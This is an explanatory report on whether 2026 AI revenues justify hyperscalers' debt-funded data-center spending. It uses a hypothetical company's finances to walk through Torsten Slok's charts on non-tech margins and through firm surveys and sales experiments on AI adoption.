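# Whether AI revenues justify hyperscalers' debt-funded capital spending in 2026

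## Why hyperscalers borrow and what it would mean for AI revenue to justify it

Hyperscalers are companies that run data centers on the largest scale. They use some of the computing power for their own products, and most of them rent out the rest. The main ones are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, singles out the same five. For most of their history, these companies paid for new buildings and machines with cash from their businesses. In 2026, several of them spent more on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) than they earned, and covered part of the gap with record bond sales.

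Economists and investors disagree about whether AI will ever bring in enough money to justify the hyperscalers' debt-funded spending. In the fall of 2026, critics led by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that companies outside tech, whose spending must eventually pay for the data centers, show no gain from AI in revenue per worker or profit margins (profit as a share of revenue). The hyperscalers mainly reply that customers already want more computing than the hyperscalers can supply and have signed up for much of the capacity under construction, and that a fast-growing data center business always spends before it earns.

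### What a data center costs, and when

An AI data center is a large building with cooling and a high-capacity power connection, filled with servers that carry AI chips and with the network equipment that links them. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses the industry's rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost and the equipment inside it for three quarters.

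Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2026 that a data center lasts 30 years or more, while the chips, servers and network gear last five to six. He also said that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them.

Larkfield, a small hypothetical company with a steady web-hosting business, decides to build an AI data center for $100 million, with $25 million going to the building and $75 million to equipment. After a year of construction, it expects to rent out the computers for $33 million a year and spend $11 million of that on electricity and staff, leaving $22 million.

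That $22 million is not all profit, because the equipment wears out. Depreciation is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected life. Larkfield's charge is about $15.8 million a year if the building lasts 30 years and the equipment lasts five. If the equipment lasted only three years, the charge would rise to nearly $26 million, and the data center would run at a loss on the same rent.

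Much therefore depends on how long an AI chip lasts, and nobody has a long record to go by. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby pointed to second-hand prices, which suggest that a chip still sells for about half its original price after three years, roughly what a six-year life would imply. Patterson answered that some components were never designed to run at full capacity around the clock, and that the failure of one cheap part can make an expensive chip worthless.

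### The path of a dollar

Suppose an accounting firm pays an AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, one dollar for an AI tool that drafts its reports. The developer owns few data centers, so it rents computers from a cloud company, in this case Larkfield. Say the developer keeps 40 cents for staff and research and pays Larkfield the other 60.

Of Larkfield's 60 cents, 20 go to electricity and staff, and about 29 cover depreciation of the building and the chips. Larkfield borrowed part of the construction money, so about 6.5 cents go to bondholders as interest. Less than 5 cents remain for shareholders, before tax. In the long run, the money for the interest comes from the accounting firm's dollar.

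In practice, these chains vary. Hyperscalers also sell AI tools to businesses without a separate developer in between, and Meta uses much of its computing to run its own social networks and sell advertising on them. Households pay for AI subscriptions too. A chain can also have an extra link, as when a hyperscaler rents AI chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company that signs up a customer before it buys the chips. Mallaby explained that if demand for AI then fell, CoreWeave would still collect its rent, and the customer that had promised to pay it, which might be Amazon or Google, would bear the loss.

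More importantly, a company in this chain can pay its suppliers with money that did not come from its customers. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years from 2027, or about $60 billion a year. According to Patterson and Mallaby, OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 was running at about $40 billion a year, and it has other costs to cover as well. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow a great deal. If it doesn't, the payments to Oracle will have to come from investors.

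Some of those investors are the developers' own suppliers. Quartz (2026), reporting on a BIS study, describes circular deals in which chipmakers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buy chips or computing over many years. A hyperscaler can thus book revenue that began as its own investment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes it hard to gauge the real demand for AI, so money from final users, like the accounting firm's dollar, has to be counted separately from payments between AI companies.

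### Free cash flow, bonds and the cost of capital

Larkfield's website business brings in $40 million a year after running costs. This is its operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. In the year Larkfield spends $100 million to build the data center, its free cash flow is minus $60 million. It can cover the gap by using savings, selling new shares or borrowing.

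Larkfield borrows by selling $60 million of bonds. A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade with one another. Each piece has a face value of $1,000, which Larkfield will repay after six years, and a coupon of 6%, meaning Larkfield pays the holder $60 a year until then. Interest on the whole issue is $3.6 million a year.

The bond's price can change after it is sold, though its coupon stays fixed. If investors grow nervous about Larkfield soon after the sale and will pay only $908 for a piece, the new holder still receives $60 a year and gains $92 at repayment. Together these give a return of about 8% a year, which is the bond's yield. Larkfield pays nothing extra on the bonds it has already sold, but when it next borrows, buyers will want a coupon of about 8%.

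Part of any yield is the going rate for lending to anyone. Investors isolate the part that reflects the borrower by subtracting the yield on government bonds of the same maturity. The remainder is the credit spread, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If six-year government bonds yield 5%, Larkfield's spread was 100 basis points when it sold its bonds and is 300 after the fall in price. Mallaby's example from August 2026 was a Meta bond of medium maturity with a spread of about 41 basis points, a sign that investors saw little risk of default.

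Larkfield has to satisfy its shareholders as well as its lenders. The other $40 million for the data center was the shareholders' cash, which they could have invested elsewhere. They get paid after the lenders, so they take more risk and expect a higher return, say 11% a year. The cost of capital is the return a company must earn to satisfy both groups. With 60% of the money at 6% and 40% at 11%, Larkfield's cost of capital is 8%.

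### From cash flow to debt, 2024 to 2026

The large tech companies turned to borrowing late. Aldasoro and colleagues found that they had long carried much less debt than other American firms because their existing businesses were profitable enough to pay for expansion. That has changed at Amazon, where free cash flow fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $11 billion in 2025, according to Business Chief's *Inside CEO Andy Jassy’s Letter to Shareholders*. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in the quarter ending in September 2026, Amazon brought in $42.4 billion and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion.

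Jassy presents this as an ordinary stage of growth. Free cash flow falls while capital spending grows faster than revenue, then recovers once the early data centers have customers and spending growth slows. Amazon went through the same cycle when it first built its cloud business. On this view, investors can learn from negative free cash flow that a company is expanding quickly, but very little about whether the expansion will be profitable.

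A hyperscaler could raise the cash by selling new shares, but Aldasoro and colleagues judged that share prices in the sector were too volatile for this and that new shares would dilute existing owners' stakes. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which the data center earns money. The BIS reported that hyperscalers' bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025 and kept climbing. By 2026, borrowing tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds (those rated unlikely to default) that American companies outside finance sold, up from under 6% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

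Bonds are only the most visible of hyperscalers' financial commitments. Larkfield could also have asked investors to set up a separate company to borrow the money and build the data center, then leased the data center from it long-term. Larkfield would have paid yearly rent in place of the capital spending, and most of the debt would have appeared on someone else's books. Hyperscalers sign many leases, guarantees and purchase agreements that bind them without being recorded as their debt. The BIS calls these off-balance-sheet commitments shadow borrowing.

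### Three tests of whether AI revenue justifies the spending

People who ask whether AI revenue justifies the borrowing may be asking whether the hyperscaler can pay its lenders, whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital, or whether the businesses that buy AI profit from it. The answers can differ, but people often treat evidence about one question as evidence about another.

Larkfield could repay its lenders even if its data center never found a customer. It owes $3.6 million a year in interest, and its website business brings in eleven times that. Two years of cash from the websites would also be enough to pay off the bonds.

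Larkfield's data center is not worth building, because it earns roughly 6.4% a year and the company's investors could earn 8% elsewhere. Larkfield pays $100 million at the start. After a year of construction, it collects $22 million at the end of each of the next five years, then sells the building for $20 million when the equipment is worn out. These receipts total $130 million, but money that arrives later is worth less because investors could have earned 8% on it in the meantime. At that rate, a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents today, and a dollar due in six years about 63 cents. The $130 million is therefore worth about $94 million today. Subtracting the initial $100 million gives the project a net present value of about minus $6 million.

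Larkfield's record would not alarm a lender. The company never misses a payment, and its accounts show a profit on the data center of about $2.6 million a year after depreciation and interest, because they don't deduct the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere. But the shareholders are worse off than if Larkfield had not spent the $100 million. If customers had started paying a year earlier, the same receipts would have been worth just over $101 million, and the project would have covered its cost of capital.

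Slok (2026), in *The Market Is Asking Questions*, asks much the same question about the whole industry: will income from AI grow fast enough to cover the cost of capital before the assets depreciate? He adds that the cost of capital can also change. If Larkfield's lenders had asked for 8% instead of 6%, its cost of capital would have been 9.2% and the loss would have been about $10 million. Companies stop building if the yield lenders require rises high enough.

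Most of the hyperscalers, like Larkfield, have a highly profitable older business behind their debts, such as Alphabet's search advertising or Amazon's retail trade. Matt Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold some of this debt. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), he calculates that the hyperscalers' debt grew by $365 billion after the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of capacity to carry debt) grew by $323 billion. Yet he considers the central risk to be that construction will outpace demand, whether or not the hyperscalers can meet their obligations. Oracle, the exception among the five, earns far less from its older business and relies heavily on one customer, OpenAI, so its ability to repay depends much more directly on AI.

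BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, whose work appears in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, offers one explanation for why a well-run company would build a data center that might not earn its cost of capital. Companies that compete for a few dominant positions tend to invest too much, because each fears losing the market more than overspending. If revenue then disappoints, they all have too much capacity at once.

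The accounting firm, at the other end of the chain, profits from its AI tool if the tool saves or earns it more than the dollar it pays. It may keep paying for a while without that gain, either from a budget for experiments or because its competitors have bought the same tool. During that time, its spending looks like healthy demand to everyone else in the chain. If the gain never comes, the firm cancels. The developer then has less to spend on computers, and the cloud company has idle chips that lose value whether or not anyone rents them.

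Customers can also do well while the builders do badly. In the 1990s, Patterson recalled, telephone and internet companies laid fiber-optic cable years before there was enough traffic to fill it, and investors were disappointed. If AI developers end up selling much the same product, competition will push prices down and leave most of the benefit with the accounting firm. Slok suggested on the podcast that the winners might be the companies that adopt AI rather than those that invented it.

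Weak profits among AI's customers are therefore a warning about the hyperscalers' returns, but not yet proof of poor ones, because the customers may just be slow to work out how to use AI. Slok said adoption will be quick if businesses work this out within six to twelve months, but a wait of two to four years would hurt the value of many assets priced for an earlier payoff. A data center that opened in 2026 with chips that last five or six years has until about 2032 to earn back the cost of its equipment.

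## Profits and revenue of companies outside the tech sector

Torsten Slok's argument is about the final customers in the chain, such as the accounting firm that pays a dollar for its AI tool. He splits the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, into the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and the rest, which he calls the S&P 493 and uses as a stand-in for companies outside big tech. He claims that the S&P 493 have gained nothing measurable from AI, and that companies in that position will not keep paying for it.

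### How the argument grew during 2026

Slok's early version of this argument, in a February note quoted by Fortune (2026), was tentative. He found no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the Magnificent Seven. He cited the economist Robert Solow, who made the same complaint about computers in 1987. Fortune (2026) noted in May that labor productivity did speed up from about 1996, and that the full benefit of the internet took several more years to show up in the data. Slok left open whether AI would follow the same course.

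By July, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech...*, he was arguing that the valuations of AI companies depend entirely on the promise of rising margins at the S&P 493. He expected those gains to take a long time in healthcare, banking, energy, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing, where companies must overhaul their processes and meet privacy rules before AI saves them money.

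Apollo's October 24 note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, states more bluntly that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to companies outside tech. Slok adds that these companies have begun to treat AI as an expense to hold down. They have to pay for most of the data centers in the long run, and they will keep buying AI only if it raises their revenue or cuts their costs. Revenue per worker and profit margins show neither. If the companies keep holding down their AI spending, AI revenue will fall short of what the builders expect.

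Slok's *The Market Is Asking Questions* links this argument to interest costs by testing whether AI income can cover the cost of capital in time. In his newsletter, *The Daily Spark*, Slok (2026) warned on November 14 that the Federal Reserve might have to raise interest rates much more than markets expected. Two days later he wrote that higher rates had so far done little harm to American companies because they had refinanced their debts at low rates during the pandemic. That refinancing does not reduce the interest a hyperscaler pays on new bonds it sells in 2026.

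### What the charts show

The first chart in the October note shows inflation-adjusted revenue per worker, which is a company's sales divided by its number of employees. At the Magnificent Seven, it rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, an increase of roughly 45%, while at the S&P 493 it has stayed near $550,000 since 2019 (Wheatley, 2026, *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing benefits from AI*).

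Profit margins follow the same pattern. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% to 25%, while those at the S&P 493 stayed around 10%, according to Slok's July chart of Bloomberg and Macrobond data (Fortune, 2026). In the October version, the Seven were approaching 30% and the others were still close to 10%, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026).

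The third chart, on productivity growth, is harder to interpret. Slok sees no sign of AI in it, but official figures put American output per hour outside farming 2.2% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and economists disagree about the cause. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the pickup since 2022 was larger than the one before the pandemic but came from fewer industries, with gains in professional services concentrated in fields such as computer systems design. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes most of the pattern to employers letting go of spare workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021. If the Kansas City Fed is right, AI may already be helping a few industries that use it heavily, but neither account supports a broad gain across the companies in Slok's second group.

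Slok's claim about customers' behavior bears most directly on AI revenue, but it is the one for which he has the least data. AI companies bill for use of their models in tokens, small units of text. Slok wrote that mainstream companies were cutting back on token spending because it weighed on their margins, and that they neither needed the latest models nor would pay for them. Wheatley describes charts of revenue per worker, margins and productivity, but none of token spending. An economist quoted in Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, also linked the slow payoff to a growing reluctance to pay, which is reasonable but still an inference. Williams (2026), in *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, credits OpenAI and Anthropic with nine of the greatest months of revenue growth in business history. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general pullback by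 customers, unless start-ups, tech companies and households more than made up for it. Slok does say that companies backed by venture capital keep raising their token spending.

TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) also explains why the payoff might never come. It likens AI to a powerful calculator and argues that companies depend on judgment, which involves trust, accountability, fairness and unwritten rules. None of its charts tests this explanation. The article allows that token prices may fall enough for ordinary companies to profit from AI, but that would create a problem for the builders. Lower prices would widen the accounting firm's margin but reduce what the developer earns on each token, so the developer would have to sell many more tokens to pay Larkfield the same rent.

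Slok's employer, Apollo, has an interest in how investors respond to his notes. It manages roughly $1 trillion, and lending is one of its main investment strategies, so readers who come to prefer bonds to shares are natural customers. On November 20, Slok told readers that investment-grade corporate bonds yielded around 6%, with much less volatility than shares, while the expected profits of S&P 500 companies were only about 4.5% of their share prices. The margin data come from outside suppliers and can be checked, so Apollo's interest matters mostly for his choice of comparisons. His notes give shareholders more reason to worry than lenders, and his preference for high-quality bonds leaves room for those of the stronger hyperscalers, which are investment grade.

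### Why sellers' profits and GDP rise first

The two lines on Slok's charts diverge mainly because one group includes the biggest sellers of AI chips and computing, while the other includes most of the buyers. Nvidia's revenue per worker can rise sharply because hyperscalers order its chips, even if AI hasn't made its employees more productive. In *Nine Charts on the AI Boom*, Kedrosky (2026) attributes the rise at the largest tech companies to both layoffs and AI use.

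Accounting rules add to the gap during construction. When Larkfield buys $75 million of equipment, its supplier records $75 million of revenue at once, while Larkfield records only $15 million a year in depreciation expense. The two companies combined therefore look highly profitable in the first year, before any customer has paid for AI. Larkfield records the rest of the expense in later years, when the sale no longer adds to the supplier's revenue.

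Earnings at hyperscalers and other companies that benefit from AI investment rose 54% in 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). Those companies supplied about half of the S&P 500's earnings growth.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, can rise for a similar reason. Statisticians add up spending by households, companies and government, then add exports and subtract imports. Larkfield's $100 million counts as investment in the year of construction. If $50 million of that went on foreign equipment, statisticians subtract it as an import, and the project adds $50 million to GDP that year, whether or not the data center has tenants. Tenants make a difference in later years, because output from renting the computers also counts toward GDP.

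On November 19, Slok estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to American growth over the previous three quarters, roughly 65% of total growth of about 2%. This is consistent with his October note, because the growth comes from spending by the companies building AI, while the companies buying it have yet to gain from it.

Slok pointed out that the 65% figure does not subtract imports and that the true boost was probably somewhat smaller. It could be much smaller. Di Giovanni's *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (New York Fed, 2026) shows that American imports of semiconductors, servers and other computing equipment have climbed. If imports made up half of the spending, for example, the contribution would fall to about 0.65 percentage points, or a third of growth.

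Growth would not necessarily have been lower by that amount without AI. The electricians and engineers who build data centers would mostly have found other work. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) makes the same point about the resources AI uses in general. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, agrees that AI spending is strong but rejects the popular idea that it alone kept the United States out of recession in 2025.

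### Goldman's comparison within the index

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts searched S&P 500 companies' second-quarter earnings reports for quantified effects of AI. Median earnings rose 17% among companies that cited measurable productivity gains, in areas such as software coding and customer support, and 14% among those that did not. Goldman did not consider the first group's growth significantly stronger.

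The size of the sample is unclear. PYMNTS, citing the financial site Seeking Alpha, reports that 2% of companies quantified the effects of AI and that 11% "of those" cited productivity gains. Taken literally, this would mean that about ten companies quantified the effects and one of them cited gains. More likely, 11% of the whole index (about 55 companies) had measured a gain on some task, and 2% (about ten companies) had measured an effect on earnings.

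Even with 55 companies, a gap of three percentage points could easily be chance. It could also reflect which companies choose to talk about AI. A well-managed company may have fast-growing earnings and also measure its projects carefully and publicize the results, without AI having caused the growth. Another may have gained from AI and not said so. Goldman's comparison also leaves out how much each company spent, so despite PYMNTS's headline, it cannot show that spending on AI fails to raise earnings. It does suggest that in mid-2026 few large companies could put a figure on their gains from AI, and that the earnings of those that could were not growing much faster than other companies' earnings.

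Goldman economist Jan Hatzius, whom TechSpot cites as disagreeing with Slok, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. A weak second quarter does not contradict that forecast, but it means there is not yet much support for it in companies' accounts.

### How AI can cut costs while margins stay flat

Suppose the accounting firm prepares 1,000 sets of company accounts a year at $1,000 each. It has five employees who cost $120,000 each a year, and its other costs are $300,000. That leaves a profit of $100,000, or a margin of 10%, which is about the same as the S&P 493's.

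The firm then buys an AI tool for $20,000 a year that does the work of one employee. One of the five leaves, and the firm does not replace them. At the old price, profit doubles. But the firm's rivals can buy the same tool. They cut their prices to win clients, and the firm has to match them until margins are back at 10%.

| | Before AI | With AI, old price | With AI, after rivals cut prices |
|---|---|---|---|
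| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $889,000 |
| Pay | $600,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| AI tool | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Other costs | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $200,000 | $89,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Revenue per worker | $200,000 | $250,000 | $222,000 |

AI has cut the firm's costs by 11%, but its margin is unchanged. The savings have gone to its clients, who pay $111,000 a year less for the same accounts. The firm cannot cancel the tool, because without it the firm would lose money at the new price. An AI product can therefore work and continue to sell without raising its customers' margins.

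Slok's other main chart, on revenue per worker, is harder to explain by competition. Revenue per worker at the accounting firm is still 11% higher after the price cuts. It would have stayed flat only if pay had been almost the firm's entire cost, because prices and staff would then have fallen by about the same proportion. Competition can explain the S&P 493's margins, but it should not have kept revenue per worker flat across companies with large costs for materials, buildings and machines.

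Whether revenue per worker is flat depends on how economists measure it. Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed found that at American public companies it grew by 2.2% a year after inflation from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.7% a year in the previous decade. Nordqvist (2026) sets out the results in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*. Growth of 2.2% a year adds up to about 14% over six years. If the Magnificent Seven had raised their revenue per worker by 45% from a similar starting level and no other company had gained, they would have to employ nearly a third of the workers in Pearce's sample to produce that average, which is far more than their real share.

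Some of the difference must come from the methods. Pearce leaves out finance, real estate and some other industries, and he adjusts each industry's sales for changes in that industry's own prices. In the accounting example, this adjustment would cancel the price cut, so revenue per worker would rise 25% instead of 11%. An adjustment for general inflation would not cancel it. Pearce's growth also doesn't prove an AI payoff, since his period begins more than three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A company can also raise revenue per worker by outsourcing. In Nordqvist's example, a business with $10 million in sales goes from 100 employees to 80, which raises its revenue per worker from $100,000 to $125,000 even if contractors now do the work of the other 20.

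Pearce's and Slok's findings on margins are easier to reconcile. Pearce found that operating margins, which leave out interest and taxes, rose from roughly 16% to 18%. He weighted companies by their sales, so the largest companies strongly affect the average. A ten-percentage-point increase at companies with a fifth of all sales would produce this rise even if margins at the other companies did not change.

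### Gains to users and new businesses

Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Slok in a post titled *Torsten Slok Beats the AI-Bear Drum*. He argued that the gains from AI may go to its users and to new businesses. Slok's charts would show neither, because an accounting firm's profits don't include the money its clients save, and start-ups are not in the S&P 493.

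The internet offers a precedent. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and large economic gains to households from good internet access. Those benefits did little for the investors who had paid for unused fiber-optic cable.

A benefit to users helps repay the cost of a data center only if somebody pays for that benefit. The accounting firm saves $120,000 on pay and pays $20,000 of that to the AI developer, which passes 60 percent, or $12,000, to Larkfield. Larkfield's bondholders have no claim on the clients' $111,000 benefit.

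Larkfield can still do well if its part of the developer's $20,000 covers its cost of capital, even though the clients got the larger share. The clients' gain may even help Larkfield, since cheaper accounts could attract more clients, and more accounts require more computing. But if hyperscalers have built too much, rents will fall, and users will gain at the expense of the people who financed the data center.

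New businesses are a more promising source of repayment because they buy AI themselves. Slok's notes partly support DeLong on this. On November 15, Slok wrote that entrepreneurial activity was still rising in every age group, that AI made it much easier to start a business, and that companies using AI expected faster employment growth than those without it. But many start-ups pay for tokens with investors' money until they have enough customers. Their spending stops if they fail, and some of the revenue of those that succeed will come from older companies that were already paying for AI.

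Williams puts capital spending by the five main hyperscalers at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 118% more than a year earlier. In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, DeLong ranks AI as an innovation in the class of Excel. He expects it to have a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run and a positive but limited effect on human welfare. If he is right, users may get most of the benefit and still not gain enough to support payments on the scale the hyperscalers need.

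### Averages, delays and the missing comparison

Large gains at a few companies barely change an average over 493. If 25 companies of average size raised their margins from 10% to 14%, the overall margin would rise from 10% to 10.2%. That change would be too small to notice on Slok's chart, even though those 25 companies might be excellent customers for AI.

Gains and losses from AI can also cancel out. Fortune (2026) uses the example of New York taxis. Google Maps briefly helped to make a taxi license one of the most valuable assets in the city, but within a few years Uber had wrecked the business. Similar gains and losses within the S&P 493 would leave the average flat even as AI transformed individual companies.

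The makeup of the S&P 493 supports Slok's argument. The group includes the hyperscaler Oracle, chipmakers such as Broadcom and Micron, and companies that sell construction machinery and power equipment to data centers. Their profits from the AI boom should have raised the group's average. If that average is flat even with AI suppliers included, the companies that only buy AI have probably done a little worse than Slok's line shows.

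Timing may matter more. Economists describe a J-curve, in which a new technology costs money before it brings gains (Fortune, 2026). If the accounting firm keeps all five employees for a year while they learn to use the tool, its costs rise by $20,000 and its margin falls to 8%. In the second year one employee leaves and the margin jumps to 20%, and in the third year competition brings it back to 10%. An economist who looked only at the beginning and the end would see no change in the margin. Delay may also help explain why executives in an Atlanta Fed survey, summarized by BMO, perceived larger productivity gains than the figures showed.

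These objections are a good defense of the claim that AI helps some companies, or will help many of them later, but a much weaker defense of the claim that most large companies were already earning substantial extra profits from AI in 2026. If all 493 companies had kept even half of what the accounting firm gained at the old price, their average margin would have risen by five percentage points, and Slok would almost certainly have noticed.

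Slok's charts don't show the margin these companies would have had without AI. In his November 14 note, he described continuing supply shocks to imports, labor and energy, which raise companies' costs. Suppose the accounting firm's rent, insurance and wages had gone up by $100,000 in the year it adopted the tool. Without AI, and with no change in its prices, its profit would have fallen to zero. With AI, it would have kept its 10% margin, and an outsider would have concluded that the tool did nothing. But the firm's accounts would show the same 10% if the tool were useless and the firm had kept its margin by charging clients more. To tell these cases apart, economists have to compare similar companies, or similar workers, with and without AI.

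## Surveys and controlled studies of firms that use AI

In the best surveys of 2025 and 2026, executives put AI's effect on sales per employee at well under 1%. Experiments on single tasks have found gains many times larger. Both findings can be right, because most companies still use AI lightly and much of the time it saves never shows up in their financial results.

### How many companies use AI, and how much

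The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said they did (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the American figure at 78% at about the same time.

The gap comes partly from weighting. The Census figure counts every company equally, while Yotzov and colleagues weighted American companies by number of staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting by staff raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, because large companies use AI more. The questions also differ. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, from text generation to robotics, and counted every company that used at least one. The Census Bureau asks about AI in a company's business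 functions. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so some of the increase across that date comes from the new wording.

About 41% of Americans reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some of them probably work for companies that don't consider themselves AI users.

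A company counts as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot one question a week or a whole department depends on it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 that AI use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

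Most American companies plan to spend little on AI in 2026, according to a survey of nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The median company in the sample had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, and median planned AI spending for 2026 was $35,000. That is roughly $300 per employee, or less than 0.1% of revenue. Companies that spend so little can't expect a large effect on profits, and their spending can't pay for many data centers.

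### What executives report about sales and costs

Yotzov and colleagues worked with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked executives at nearly 6,000 companies how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives could choose no effect, a rise or fall of up to 5%, or a larger change.

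About 89% of the executives chose "no effect". The researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. The averages for the United States, Britain and Germany were between 0.24% and 0.29%, and Australia's was 0.49%. In Britain, information and communications companies reported the largest gain, at 0.8%.

The sample is unusually good. The American and British teams recruited executives by phone, checked who they were and did not pay them, and the panels' sales and employment figures have tracked official statistics for years. But the question is hard to answer. An executive whose sales per employee rose by 3% has to guess how much of that was due to AI, and one who suspects a gain of 0.5% may well tick "no effect". If all of the 89% had overlooked a gain of that size, the true average would be a little over 0.7%,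 which is more than twice the published figure but still small.

When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly, the executives estimated that AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and used the answers to calculate the change in revenue per worker. This was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

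The researchers attribute the gap mainly to delay, since a company may work faster or offer a better product before its sales rise. Some of the gap may never close, though. An executive who sees staff finish their reports early will naturally call that higher productivity, even if the company has nothing more to sell.

Neither survey measured profit. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, came closer by asking 4,454 chief executives about both revenue and costs in its 2026 survey. According to the trade publication People Matters, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, 12% had seen both, and the remaining third had seen one but not the other. The 56% is lower than the 89% who reported no effect in *Firm Data on AI*, perhaps because a company can cut its costs without raising its sales per employee. However, PwC's figures count every company that benefited, no matter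 how small the benefit.

An executive at the consulting firm EY gave a similar account in September 2026, saying that clients were still not seeing substantial revenue gains or cost reductions (The Information, *Businesses Still Don't See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says*). The executive had also met no client who wanted to slow down spending on AI. This was one consultant's impression of companies that pay for advice, so it can't show how common weak returns or steady spending are. But the report of steady spending is some evidence against Torsten Slok's claim that companies outside tech are cutting back. EY earns money when clients pursue AI projects, so its admission of weak results is more credible than its report of steady demand.

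Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger gains in the future. They predicted that AI would raise sales per employee by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them predicted about 2.25%. Even so, executives at 60% of companies expected no effect.

These executives have forecast their own sales well a year ahead, but their companies have little experience of AI to go on. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed offers a partial test of how well businesses forecast their use of AI. In 2023, they overestimated how fast it would spread. Their late 2025 forecasts were nearly right, as over 20% expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. However, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Fortune's *90%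 of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) likewise reports no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. Executives can apparently predict whether they will buy AI better than how it will affect their companies.

### What experiments and comparisons find

In early studies of workers' output, AI assistants helped programmers finish a coding task 55.8% faster and made customer support workers about 15% more productive. Neither result shows whether the employer sold more or spent less.

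Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured sales directly in seven experiments at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. In each experiment, the company randomly chose some customers or products to receive a service that used generative AI and kept its usual practice for the rest. Prices stayed the same. Each experiment had tens of thousands to millions of participants, so the two groups should have differed in little besides AI.

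The largest effect came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything. Among about 44,600 consumers who asked for help, those who got the chatbot spent 16.3% more than those who got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The retailer's staff handled only complaints after a sale, so the experiment compared the chatbot with no service at all. A company that already answers such questions should expect a smaller gain.

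Gains were smaller where the retailer already had a working system. AI that interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish raised sales by roughly 2% to 3% compared with basic translation. AI-written product descriptions, shown alongside any human-written ones, raised sales by a similar amount. AI-written titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect.

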